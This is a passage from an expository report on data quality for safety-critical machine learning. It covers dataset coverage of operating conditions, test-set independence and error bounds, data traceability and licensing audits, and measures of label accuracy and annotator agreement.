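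For example, in their 2024 work on aircraft landing, Cappi and colleagues set ranges for six numbers: the aircraft's distance from the runway, its vertical and lateral angles of approach, and its yaw, pitch and roll. An aircraft within all six ranges is in what they call the landing approach cone. To make the recognition task manageable, they also required that the runway have the standard striped marking at its start and be fully visible, and that the aircraft be in the approach cone of only one runway.

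They also distinguished completeness from representativeness, which the DDS discusses together. A dataset is complete if it covers the ODD according to specified criteria, and representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and each parameter follows its specified distribution. The work produced a public dataset, LARD, which combines computer-generated images with frames from real landings.

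Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared each of LARD's 12,212 training images with the operational design domain. Only 7,868, about 64%, were inside the approach cone. Cappi and colleagues had reported that the training images span the whole cone, which can be true even if many images lie outside it. Dario and colleagues used only the aircraft's recorded position and angles for this check. They could not check weather or light because LARD's metadata does not include them.

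The other problem was in the ODD itself. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, write that sampling from the original cone produced unrealistic landings. They add that the first version included only airports with a single runway, whereas airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. A dataset could have complied fully with that ODD and still missed the airports that handle most commercial traffic, and comparing the dataset with the ODD would not have exposed the gap.

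Bougacha and colleagues started from the 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with usable images. They made the permitted yaw and roll depend on the distance to the runway, and generated about 110,000 images with five tools. They drew values uniformly within each range, so an aircraft at the edge of the permitted angle is as likely as one on the centre line. This gives coverage in Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's sense, which suits training. A performance test under REC 6 would still require finding out how aircraft are distributed on real approaches. The new ODD remains limited to good weather, partly because some of the tools cannot generate other conditions.

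### Measuring the match

Once a team has a target distribution, it has to decide how closely the data must match it. Statisticians often use the chi-squared test. For each category, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected number of instances and divides the result by the expected number. It then adds up these values across all categories. A large total means that the data probably do not come from the target distribution.

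The result of this test depends on the number of images, so a team could pass by collecting less data. In the invented sun-elevation example, 12% of images are taken at night instead of 20%, and the other three ranges each have slightly too many. With 100 images, the chi-squared total is 4, below the 7.8 needed to reject the match at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 images in the same proportions, the total is 400, and the dataset fails.

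The German Aerospace Center's *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* found the same with 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters. The test rejected even a variable that matched its target almost perfectly. The researchers therefore used two measures that do not grow with the number of instances. Cramér's V divides the chi-squared total by the number of instances and takes the square root. The Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies each category's target share by the logarithm of the ratio of the target share to the found share, then adds up the results. Both are zero for a perfect match.

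For the sun-elevation example, V is 0.20 and the divergence is 0.026. On the researchers' own scales, 0.20 is the border between "good" and "moderate", while 0.026 is "excellent". EASA sets no thresholds. A single figure can therefore hide the shortage of night images, which would matter to a railway.

The measures also disagreed on the real data. The researchers divided the relative altitude of the two aircraft into bins, and the simulated encounters filled 90% of them. But most of the encounters fell within 500 feet of each other, while the target distribution was spread out to 2,800 feet. The divergence was 1.04, a clear fail, but V was 0.17, which counts as "good". The researchers lacked flight data and had set the target by expert judgement, so the mismatch could be due to the target as much as to the encounters.

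### People in health data

If a dataset of patients doesn't cover some group of people, the model may work badly for them. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, cited by Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, examined where American studies that trained clinical models got their patients. In 71% of the studies, at least some patients came from California, Massachusetts or New York, while 34 states supplied no patients to any of the studies.

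The STANDING Together initiative produced recommendations on how to document such gaps, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues set out in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. More than 350 experts from 58 countries contributed, and a panel voted on the wording in several rounds. HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025) reports that the first 18 of the 29 recommendations are about documenting health datasets and the rest are for people who use the data. The recommendations are needed because medical AI can work well for some people and leave others behind, according to the University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI*.

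The recommendations aim to make a dataset's limits clear, so they are a form of disclosure. This approach is sensible because a hospital in Leeds and one in Lagos need different proportions of patient groups. Someone still has to compare the documented patients with each hospital's own, and an honestly documented dataset may be unsuitable for both.

To make the comparison easier in any field, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest that dataset makers state the purpose of the data and the target population, say which concept of representativeness they followed, describe the sampling in enough detail for others to repeat it, and report how well the result matches that concept. Chasalow and Levy, drawing on the history of the word, similarly write that "representative" can "rarely stand alone". One of their examples is *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The researchers wanted a city as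 representative as possible of American life, but left the answers of Black residents out of the results.

### Keeping the sets apart

Even a test set that matches operating conditions gives a false score if the model has already seen its contents, a problem Cappi and colleagues call data leakage. They define two datasets as independent if nobody can predict the data in one by looking at the other. Taken literally, this definition would rule out any two sets of railway images, since both show signals. Independence should therefore mean that no training instance gives special help with any particular test instance.

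REC 39 forbids overlap between the training and test sets. REC 43 extends this to instances that are nearly the same, such as consecutive frames from one video. If a developer splits FRSign at random, with 80% of the images for training, a test image from the middle of a sequence has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two adjacent frames in the training set. Developers also often make altered copies of their images, such as rotated or darkened ones, to get more training data, and these copies must go into the same set as the original.

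REC 43 covers redundancy between training and test data, and the early clause that Picard and colleagues quote covers validation and test data. The recommendations don't mention every pair of sets, but Cappi and colleagues say in their explanation that independence should hold between all three sets and within each of them.

The test set should differ from the training set in the ways that conditions in service will differ from the training data. Splitting FRSign by video sequence keeps neighbouring frames in the same set. But the camera train travelled the same line repeatedly, so the same signal post and background probably appear in several sequences. Dario and colleagues split LARD by runway, with 22 runways for training, 5 for validation and 79 others for testing. Bougacha and colleagues split by airport, since two runways at one airport share their surroundings. A railway that will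 use its system on a single line could defend a split by sequence, because the system will meet those same signals. If it plans to cover the whole country, it should keep entire lines out of the training data.

Under REC 40 and 41, the test set must stay secret until the team has fully validated the model, and the testers decide how much they can tell the developers without influencing them. Otherwise developers can adjust a model to the test, even unintentionally. Anyone can download FRSign and LARD, so neither can meet this requirement, and a railway would have to film a private test set. Secrecy also conflicts with how Cappi and colleagues checked their landing data in 2024, since comparing the training and test sets would normally show the developers what the test set looks like. Under REC 41, the testers could make the comparison themselves and report only that large runways are scarce.

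### The test-set bound

The last recommendation, REC 44, concerns the number of test instances. Picard and colleagues had asked for enough data to estimate performance with appropriate confidence, and pointed to a family of formulas named after the mathematician Sergei Bernstein. The published DDS prints one formula:

p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂L/n) + 2L/n, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here n is the number of test instances, p̂ is the share the model got wrong, and p is the unknown error rate in operation. The team chooses δ, the risk it accepts that the formula's limit is too low. L is the natural logarithm of 1/δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and L is about 3.

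The DDS does not derive the formula. It cites two sources, one on images of mouth cancer and the other on data quality in general. In each case, the entry two places later in the reference list is a paper on safety guarantees for neural networks, which is probably what Cappi and colleagues meant to cite. The formula follows in a few steps from the multiplicative Chernoff inequality, a standard result on how far an average can deviate from its expected value.

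1. Assume that the model gets each instance wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The inequality says that the probability of an observed rate p̂ at or below (1 − ε)p is at most exp(−npε²/2).
2. Set this limit equal to δ and solve for ε, which gives ε = √(2L/(np)). With probability at least 1 − δ, then, p̂ ≥ p − √(2pL/n). (If ε comes out above 1, the right-hand side is negative and the statement is true anyway.)
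3. The unknown p is now on both sides. Write a for √(2L/n), so that p − a√p − p̂ ≤ 0. This is a quadratic in √p, and it means that √p ≤ (a + √(a² + 4p̂))/2.
4. Since √(a² + 4p̂) is never more than a + 2√p̂, it follows that √p ≤ a + √p̂.
5. Put this back into p ≤ p̂ + a√p. The result is p ≤ p̂ + a√p̂ + a², which is the formula in the DDS.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 10,000 test instances. The observed error rate is 1%, the middle term adds 0.24 percentage points, and the last term adds 0.06. The team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 1.30%.

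If the model makes no errors, the formula reduces to 2L/n, and the team needs 5,992 instances without an error to show that p is at most 0.001. This is rather cautious. An exact calculation gives 2,995, the number of instances that a model with an error rate of 0.001 would have a 5% chance of passing without an error. The table gives the number of instances that the DDS formula requires at 95% confidence.

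| Errors on the test set | To show p ≤ 1% | To show p ≤ 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 5,992 |
| 1 | 944 | 9,440 |
| 10 | 2,374 | 23,732 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases the required number of instances only from 5,992 to 13,816. Rarer errors have a much larger effect, because the number of instances is proportional to 1/p. Showing that p is at most 10⁻⁹ would take about 6 billion instances without an error, or some 57,000 times the size of FRSign. Aviation uses rates of around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures. A rate per image is a different quantity, but the calculation shows why nobody expects to demonstrate such safety by testing a single recogniser on images.

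Under REC 44, the size of the test set "shall satisfy" the formula. But the formula is a theorem that holds for every n, so even a test set of ten instances satisfies it. The limit it gives is then useless, since ten instances with no errors show only that p is at most 60%. The recommendation sets a size only when the team has also chosen the highest error rate it can accept. The DDS does not tell the team to choose this rate, which belongs in the DRS.

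Cappi and colleagues state that the formula assumes independent instances drawn from the target distribution. Video frames violate the independence assumption. If a model trained on other images classified all 105,352 images in FRSign correctly, the formula would put its error rate at no more than 0.006%. But those images come from 393 sequences, and a model that classifies one frame correctly will usually classify the next correctly too. If each sequence counts as one instance, the limit is 1.5%, more than 250 times as high. The appropriate limit lies somewhere between the two, but the formula can't be used to determine where.

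The wrong mixture of conditions does as much harm. An invented model, for example, misreads 0.5% of signals by day and 10% by night. Its test set has 9,800 day images and 200 night images, so it makes about 69 errors, and the formula gives a limit of 0.95%. If a fifth of the signals in service appear at night, the real error rate is 2.4%. The limit is calculated correctly, but it applies to a railway where only 2% of signals appear at night, as in the test set.

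The right mixture leaves few instances of anything rare. If fog makes up 1% of operation, a proportional test set of 10,000 images has 100 with fog. A model that reads all 100 correctly could still misread up to 6% of signals in fog. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a team that kept strictly to REC 6 would need about 600,000 images, while a team that used Neyman's weights could deliberately film 6,000 in fog. The same problem arises with small groups of patients.

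Reusing a test set also weakens the result, which is the statistical reason for REC 40. If a team tests 100 finished models on the same 10,000 instances and keeps the best, it has had 100 chances of a lucky score. It can correct for this by dividing δ by 100, which raises the limit for a model with a 1% observed error rate from 1.30% to 1.54%. The correction is valid only if the team fixed all the models before seeing any test results.

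In addition to a test set, Cappi and colleagues want rules that keep the system within its operating conditions and a way to stop the model from running on data outside the distribution. Dario and colleagues built a simple version of these safeguards for runway images. One program checks the aircraft's position and angles against the approach cone before the model processes the image. Another measures the image's brightness, saturation, variety of tones and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training data. They also needed a third program to monitor the model, because it can fail on an image that passes both checks.

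## Traceability

If a runtime monitor keeps rejecting images from one camera, the railway needs traceability to find out which training images came from that camera and which other models were trained on them. Picard and colleagues call data traceable if somebody can verify its lineage, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. Cappi and colleagues extend traceability to the links between everything a project produces, including requirements, datasets and models. These links let a team reproduce a result, find the origin of an image, track private information through the files and work out what a change will affect.

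### Links between data, models and people

Every instance has to be traceable to its source, such as a camera run or a web page, and every derived file, such as a crop or a compressed copy, to its parent and the operation that produced it. Each dataset version has to be traceable to every model trained or evaluated on it, because people often find faults in the data long after training. The DDS also links the datasets to the ODD (REC 4), each label to its annotator (REC 38) and each change to the user who made it (REC 19).

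Cappi and colleagues suggest keeping each source's data in a separate folder, and keeping the originals when the team standardizes names, units or compression. The folders show where each original image came from. Once the team has cut up and mixed images from several folders, it can trace a model's data back to those folders only if it kept a written record of each step.

REC 8 requires a team to be able to regenerate or restore any data used to train or test a model. The team can save the data, keep the means to recompute it, or combine the two. Recomputing the data requires more than the raw files. For example, if a program darkens images by a random amount, the team also needs a record of the program's version, its settings and the seed (the number that starts the random sequence) to reproduce the same images.

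When a team collects data in rounds, REC 9 calls for configuration management, which means giving each state of a project its own identifier. FRSign's crew filmed twice a month, so a model trained in spring and another trained in autumn could have learned from different images under the same dataset name. A new version number after each round lets the team tell the two sets of images apart.

### Access, logs and hashes

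REC 18 to 23 protect the data from unintended or unnoticed changes. REC 18 limits each person's access to what their role requires. For example, the designers of the learning algorithm should be able to read the final dataset, except for the secret test set, but not change it. REC 19 requires a reason, a log entry and a named user for every modification. REC 20 and 21 recommend a protocol for people with write access, who should also tell colleagues whom a change may affect.

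REC 22 requires measures that guarantee integrity and gives a cryptographic hash as an example. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different string. The railway can compute a hash for every image, list the hashes in a file called a manifest, and hash the manifest. The manifest's hash identifies the exact dataset version. After sending the data to a supplier, the railway can ask the supplier to recompute the hashes, which satisfies REC 23.

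Hashes also make REC 8 testable, because a regenerated crop should have the same hash as the original crop. But a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, so a label that was wrong from the start will pass every check. Any edit also changes the hash, so finding a darkened or recompressed copy of an image requires a recorded link from the copy to its parent.

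### From raw video to model

The table traces the railway images from the camera to the finished model. It combines the DDS recommendations with the information a team would need if something went wrong.

| Step | Record to keep | Use of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Sequence number, owner and terms of use, camera serial number, exposure, time, position, hash | Find all footage from one camera or owner |
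| Selected frames | Sequence and frame number, rule for choosing frames | Return to the video, or choose again |
| Crops | Parent frame, coordinates of the box, output size, program version | Recompute a crop after correcting its box |
| Augmented copies | Parent crop, operation, settings, seed | Remove or rebuild copies along with the parent |
| Splits | Set assigned to each sequence, dataset version | See whether a fault reached training or testing |
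| Model | Manifest hashes of its training, validation and test sets | List the affected models |

FRSign's metadata covers part of the first row, since it includes the camera used for each sequence. A railway would also need the serial number, because it may own several cameras of the same type and only one may be faulty.

Suppose a loose camera lens blurred 12 sequences in March, or 3,216 frames at FRSign's average of 268 frames per sequence. According to the split record, nine of the sequences are in the training set, one is in the validation set and two are in the test set. The team had made four altered copies of each training crop, so the training set contains 9,648 blurred copies in addition to the 2,412 blurred originals.

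The older of the railway's two models was trained on a dataset version that predates March, so its training is sound. Only its score is in doubt, because the team has since tested it on the new test set. The team can drop the two test sequences and recalculate the score. The newer model was trained on the blurred crops and may need retraining. Its settings are also suspect because the team chose them using the validation set. Without the split record, the team would have to treat both models as faulty.

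Suppose a regional railway that lent some of the footage withdraws its permission. The search is the same but starts from the owner's name. If the team deletes the files at the owner's request, it can no longer regenerate the training data as REC 8 requires. The DDS does not resolve this conflict. A sensible compromise would be to delete the images but keep their identifiers and hashes, so that the team can recognise the files if they turn up again. Deleting the images does not remove their effect on a model already trained on them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes training on data as expensive and largely irreversible.

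### Data from the web and from other datasets

An organization that collects its own data, such as a railway filming its signals, can keep records from the first day. People who train language models mostly use text that others wrote, often from datasets that had already been combined. Mahari and colleagues found that the original sources are often lost after several rounds of repackaging, and their volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to recover them. They say developers leave out the lineage because attribution takes a lot of work at this scale and naming sources invites copyright claims.

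A dataset's terms of use can be lost along with its source. Mahari and colleagues audited 44 collections, containing 1,858 datasets, that developers use to fine-tune language models (train them further for particular tasks). For each dataset, annotators gathered licence information from GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code and the research paper. They looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data, as opposed to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require attribution, or require people to release adaptations on the same terms (share-alike). If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest.

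The annotators found no licence for about 31% of the datasets, but the platforms showed none for 69% to 72%. Mahari and colleagues also report how often each platform was more permissive than the authors' own licence. Their count includes datasets for which the platform showed no licence and the audit found a non-commercial one. The last column, calculated from their figures, excludes those datasets.

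| Platform | No licence shown | Too permissive, as reported | Too permissive, with a licence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 9% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 16% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 2% |

Missing licences were therefore a bigger problem than wrong ones, but wrong ones are more dangerous because they look reliable. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, but the audit confirmed only 176. It found no licence from the authors for 164, and a non-commercial or academic licence for 122. Mahari and colleagues think uploaders often mistook code licences for data licences.

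*A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) treats OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. The restricted group depends on this choice, which is debatable because the terms are a contract and may not bind somebody who merely downloads text that another person generated.

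### Tracing every layer

Even an accurate licence doesn't show what a dataset was built from. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, built an AI agent at LG AI Research that reads a dataset's web pages, lists the datasets, models and tools that went into it, and repeats the search for each of those. Starting from 3,612 datasets, the agent found 17,429 separate items, but licence terms for only 8,072 of them. More than half of the starting datasets depended on at least one other item, and the longest chain of dependencies was 16 steps.

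Kim and colleagues score each item in a dataset's chain of sources for legal risk on 14 criteria. For each criterion, the dataset receives the worst score found anywhere in the chain. UltraFeedback, for example, has the permissive MIT licence and looks safe for commercial use, but its chain includes text from GPT-4 and from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, which puts it in the highest risk class. Of the 2,852 datasets that were commercially usable under their own terms, only 605 remained so after tracing.

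The worst-score rule makes 605 a cautious figure. One vague entry such as "web data" can give a whole dataset a high risk score, however little of the data came from there, and a high score doesn't prove that using the data is illegal. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that a developer who reads only the top-level licence will miss a lot.

The agent also identified dependencies and licence terms more accurately than lawyers did. Kim and colleagues gave 216 datasets to five lawyers and compared the answers with a reference list agreed on by legal experts. They measured overlap, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. The agent scored 81% for dependencies and 96% for licence terms, while the lawyers scored 64% and 88%. The agent still made errors, and missing a dependency means missing everything beneath it. LG AI Research has attorneys check the findings in its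 public database, but its *About NEXUS* does not guarantee their accuracy.

Two studies from Queen's University in Canada follow the chain in the other direction, from datasets to models on Hugging Face and on to applications on GitHub. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.92 million models and found that only 7.1% declared any training dataset in their metadata, so the rest can't be traced this way. Of 1,015 permissively labelled datasets in the traceable chains, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, which permissive licences require people to pass on.

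In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains linking datasets, models and applications, and found that 62.3% passed through at least one dataset, model or application without a declared licence. For example, the popular text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has the permissive Apache-2.0 licence and is used in 1,656 applications, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. Among chains with a licence at every step, permissive licences reached the application in 95.1% of cases and share-alike terms in 4.7%. No category with real restrictions exceeded 7%.

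This last figure doesn't show that developers took care over dataset licences, because they choose permissive licences by default. An application under the MIT licence counts as preserving a permissive dataset's terms even if its maker never looked at the dataset. It is also unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model at all. The most useful finding may be that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model was trained on an unlicensed dataset. Clarifying the terms of a few, such as the image collection ImageNet-1K, would resolve many of these cases.

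Books3 shows the legal risk of losing track of where data came from. Somebody packaged 196,640 books from a pirate library, and the dataset circulated under an MIT label, although the rights holders had not licensed the books. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023, after several companies had trained models on it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court found that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, so liability depended on where the copies came from. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

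### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with their versions and licences. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable file that also lists models and datasets. In July 2026, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran an open-source generator on every Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, 2026). Of the 97,940 resulting bills, 38,542 (39.35%) contained information about datasets, and 73.14% contained a licence. Dataset information appeared in the bills of 65% of models that linked to a research paper and 35% of the others.

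The 39% is much higher than the 7.1% in the Queen's study, at least partly because that study counted every model on the site, including the many that hardly anyone downloads. Even so, a filled field may contain little information. Nearly every bill had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found only 211 that went beyond placeholder text. A dataset entry may likewise name only one of several sources or omit the version, in which case the railway's engineers could not tell whether a model was trained on the March footage.

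The generator left seven fields about the model, including its intended use, empty in all 97,940 bills, which suggests that it missed text some publishers had written. It may also have missed datasets, so the share of publishers who disclose dataset information could be higher than 39.35%, the rate at which the generator found it.

### The Data & Trust Alliance standards

Companies that buy or share data have begun to agree on what a provenance record should contain. The Data & Trust Alliance is a consortium of large firms, and 19 of them, including IBM, Pfizer and Nielsen, worked on its proposal. According to IAPP's *Leading corporations proposed data provenance standards aims to enhance quality*, they cut 53 candidate standards to eight. Data & Trust Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) lists these as:

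- source
- lineage
- legal rights
- privacy and protection
- generation date
- data type
- generation method
- intended use and restrictions

Each dataset also gets a unique identifier for its provenance metadata. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, a talk by a Cisco engineer, lists the version of the standard, the dataset's title and the location of the metadata as further baseline fields. The trade site CMS Critic reported that version 1.0.0 groups the eight categories into three standards and includes more specific questions about privacy technology.

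These fields would help the railway with borrowed footage because they record who owns it and the terms of its use. According to the committee page of the standards body OASIS, they describe a dataset or, at the finest level, a table or column, so the railway would also need a frame-by-frame lineage like the one above.

There is little evidence of use so far. IBM led the early testing in 2024, according to its chief privacy officer (Montgomery, 2024). IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports shorter reviews for clearing data and early signs of better data quality. That is encouraging, but IBM helped to write the standards. In March 2025, OASIS (2025) announced a committee to turn the standards into a formal technical standard, with backing from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. In December 2025 the committee was still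 waiting for the Alliance's study of use cases, according to the committee's minutes. It released a draft, *Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, for public review in May 2026.

### Privacy, secrecy, cost and trust

Detailed records can expose people. Anyone with a staff roster could use the time and position of each railway image to work out who was driving, and the logs of changes and labels also record individual employees' work. But Cappi and colleagues count confidentiality among the benefits of traceability, since a team can protect or delete personal information only if it knows which files contain it. The railway can meet both concerns by replacing names with codes and restricting access to the key that links them.

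Secrecy is hard to reconcile with tracing. Companies see their choice of training data as a competitive advantage, and publishing it may bring lawsuits. They can still keep full records internally, and the summary of training content that the EU requires them to publish is far less detailed than a complete lineage. A company could also publish only the hash of its manifest, the list of files in the dataset. The hash would disclose none of the files but would let a court or auditor confirm later that nobody had altered the list. Developers who build on the model would still have to trust the company about the model's origins.

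The cost of tracing a dataset's origin depends mostly on when the work happens. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, a lawyer took about 40 minutes and cost $207 per dataset, while the agent took 53 seconds and cost $0.29. For all 3,612 starting datasets, that would be about $748,000 against $1,050. The agent's figure covers computing time but not building the system or paying the attorneys who check it. Recording the origin at the start is cheaper than either. For example, FRSign's makers needed only one entry per video sequence to record the camera for every image in it.

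The most serious weakness of these records is that people fill them in themselves, usually without anyone checking. Erfan and colleagues describe several systems that reduce the need for trust. One, AIBoMGen, produces a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the data. Others use secure hardware to prove that a particular run used particular files. These systems would catch a developer who swapped datasets or left one out, but they can't establish whether a dataset's licence was valid before it entered the system. For example, a signed bill for a model trained on Books3 could list the correct files and hashes under an MIT licence that nobody had the right to grant.

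## Label accuracy and label consistency

Even a traceable, unaltered label can be wrong, so the labels themselves need checking. Cappi and colleagues distinguish label accuracy from label consistency. A label is accurate if it matches the true answer. Labels are consistent if the same object gets the same label wherever it appears in the dataset, and if different annotators give similar labels to the same data.

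Labels can be consistent and still be wrong. In FRSign, where a whole video sequence shares one label, a single misjudgement would give every image in the sequence the same wrong label.

RVL-CDIP, the most popular test for software that sorts documents by type, contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as "letter", "memo" or "invoice", but the dataset's makers never published definitions of them. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote the missing definitions, and seven student volunteers then read all 400,000 pages over about two years. They found wrong labels on about 10.5% of the pages, ranging from 1.5% of résumés to 31% of letters. Of the pages wrongly labeled "letter" that they could relabel, 84% were memos. Larson and Leach derived their definitions from the pages, so a team that distinguished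 letters from memos differently would get a different error rate.

The training and test sets contain the same kinds of labeling mistakes, so a model that learns to repeat a mistake is scored as correct. For example, most scans showing only a notice that the image is not available online have the label "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement.

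### REC 26 to 38

The table lists the labelling recommendations in the DDS, with examples of how a railway might follow them.

| REC | Recommendation | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Experts check accuracy on a representative subset | A signalling engineer reviews images of every signal state |
| 27 | The same object gets the same label | A violet lamp is "violet" even if one camera shows it as red |
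| 28 | Experts look for ambiguous data, and the annotation procedure covers how to treat it | A written rule for lamps hidden by glare |
| 29 | Checks of accuracy and consistency have the same precision | One tolerance for both |
| 30 | Experts check consistency and correct labels | Annotators report doubtful labels and an engineer decides |
| 31 | People, preferably, label ambiguous data | Software labels only the clear images |
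| 32 | The team checks any automatic labelling from end to end | A test of how the software handles glare |
| 33 | The team assesses the annotators' ability | A trial on signals with known states |
| 34 | Experts approve the instructions | An engineer signs the labelling guide |
| 35 | The team verifies a statistically significant sample | A second look at several hundred labels |
| 36 | A long run of one label triggers a check | A reviewer inspects 500 "steady green" images in a row |
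| 37 | Annotators receive data in random order | Shuffled video sequences |
| 38 | Each label is traceable to its annotator | A code for each annotator |

REC 33 to 38 are meant to prevent annotation bias, which Cappi and colleagues define as distortion that arises when a label depends on something other than the information in the data. For example, an annotator who has just marked 200 near-identical images as green may mark the next one green without looking properly. Such runs occur because similar files are often stored together, and assigning images at random breaks them up. A railway labelling blinking signals would have to shuffle whole sequences instead, because a single image can't show blinking.

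Two teams that audited large datasets did nearly the opposite of REC 37, for good reasons. Larson and Leach gave annotators batches of 1,000 pages from one category. They suggest that reviewing a whole category exposes people to more borderline cases and to patterns that appear only across many pages. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled part of ImageNet and gave each annotator a group of related classes, so that easily confused classes came up together. A sensible compromise would be to shuffle the data for the first round of labelling and sort it by label for the review.

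REC 28 and 34 work best if experts can foresee the difficult cases. Volkov and colleagues expected that earlier research on ImageNet's problems would let them write reliable guidelines in advance, but it did not. At first they asked annotators to mark every visible object, but some objects were so small that the result depended on how hard each person looked. They changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight, and went back over the earlier images. A labelling guide therefore needs version numbers, as the data does, so that a team can tell which labels follow an old rule.

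REC 35 leaves the sample size open. If a reviewer finds 10 wrong labels in a random sample of 200, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 9.0%, at 95% confidence. With 25 wrong labels in 500, the range narrows to between 3.3% and 7.3%. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends inspecting at least 500 instances. It also reports that the makers of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, inspected 300 instances and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and found 23.9%. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a gap, so the first reviewers must have missed errors or judged them more leniently, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

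Cappi and colleagues also mention the common shortcut of rechecking only the labels on which a model performs worst. They note that it assumes most labels are right. This shortcut would have missed the "advertisements" in RVL-CDIP, because the models agreed with the wrong labels.

### Measuring agreement

A team can measure consistency without knowing the true answers by giving the same instances to two annotators. Suppose they label 100 signal images as "stop" or "go". They agree on "stop" for 45 images and on "go" for 35, and they split the other 20 evenly, with 10 in each direction. They agree on 80% of the images, but two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

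κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator chose "stop" for 55 images and "go" for 45. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have picked "stop" with probability 0.55 × 0.55 and "go" with probability 0.45 × 0.45, so p_e is the sum, 0.505. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

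Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. Suppose the annotators now look for violet signals. They agree on "not violet" for 92 images and on "violet" for 2. They disagree on the other 6, with each annotator choosing "violet" for 3 of them. Observed agreement rises to 0.94, but each annotator chose "not violet" 95 times, so chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa falls to about 0.37.

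For this reason, some studies also report Kilem Gwet's AC1 coefficient. With two labels, it sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one label. In the violet example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives an AC1 of about 0.93.

| | Stop or go | Violet or not |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.37 |
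| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Both figures for the violet signals are correct. The annotators agree on nearly every image, as AC1 indicates, but of the eight images in which at least one of them saw violet, both saw it in only two. A railway would want to know this, so agreement on the rare label should be reported separately.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers use it because it works with more than two annotators, with missing labels, and with labels on a scale, where "slightly offensive" is closer to "offensive" than to "harmless". As the table shows, a rare label still affects alpha.

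Researchers have not settled on a minimum acceptable kappa or alpha. On a well-known scale from 1977, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial", whereas Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, would draw only tentative conclusions from an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8. Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary. High agreement also does not show that labels are correct, because two annotators who follow the same wrong instruction could have a kappa of 1.

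### What dataset makers report

Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which mentioned human annotation or validation. Of these, 52% reported a figure for agreement between annotators and only 18% reported an error rate. Papers that estimated an error rate from part of the data usually checked 200 instances. About half of the papers that gave an agreement figure did not interpret it, and some described values below 0.3 as reasonable. Of the papers in which several people labelled each instance, 46% did not clearly explain how the makers chose a single label.

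Klie and colleagues rated about 30% of the papers as subpar, meaning the papers reported no quality control beyond, at most, combining several annotators' labels. The first author did all the ratings, and some teams may have run checks they did not report. However, the sample came from leading conferences and favoured popular datasets, so Klie and colleagues expect the average dataset to be worse.

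### Errors in standard test sets

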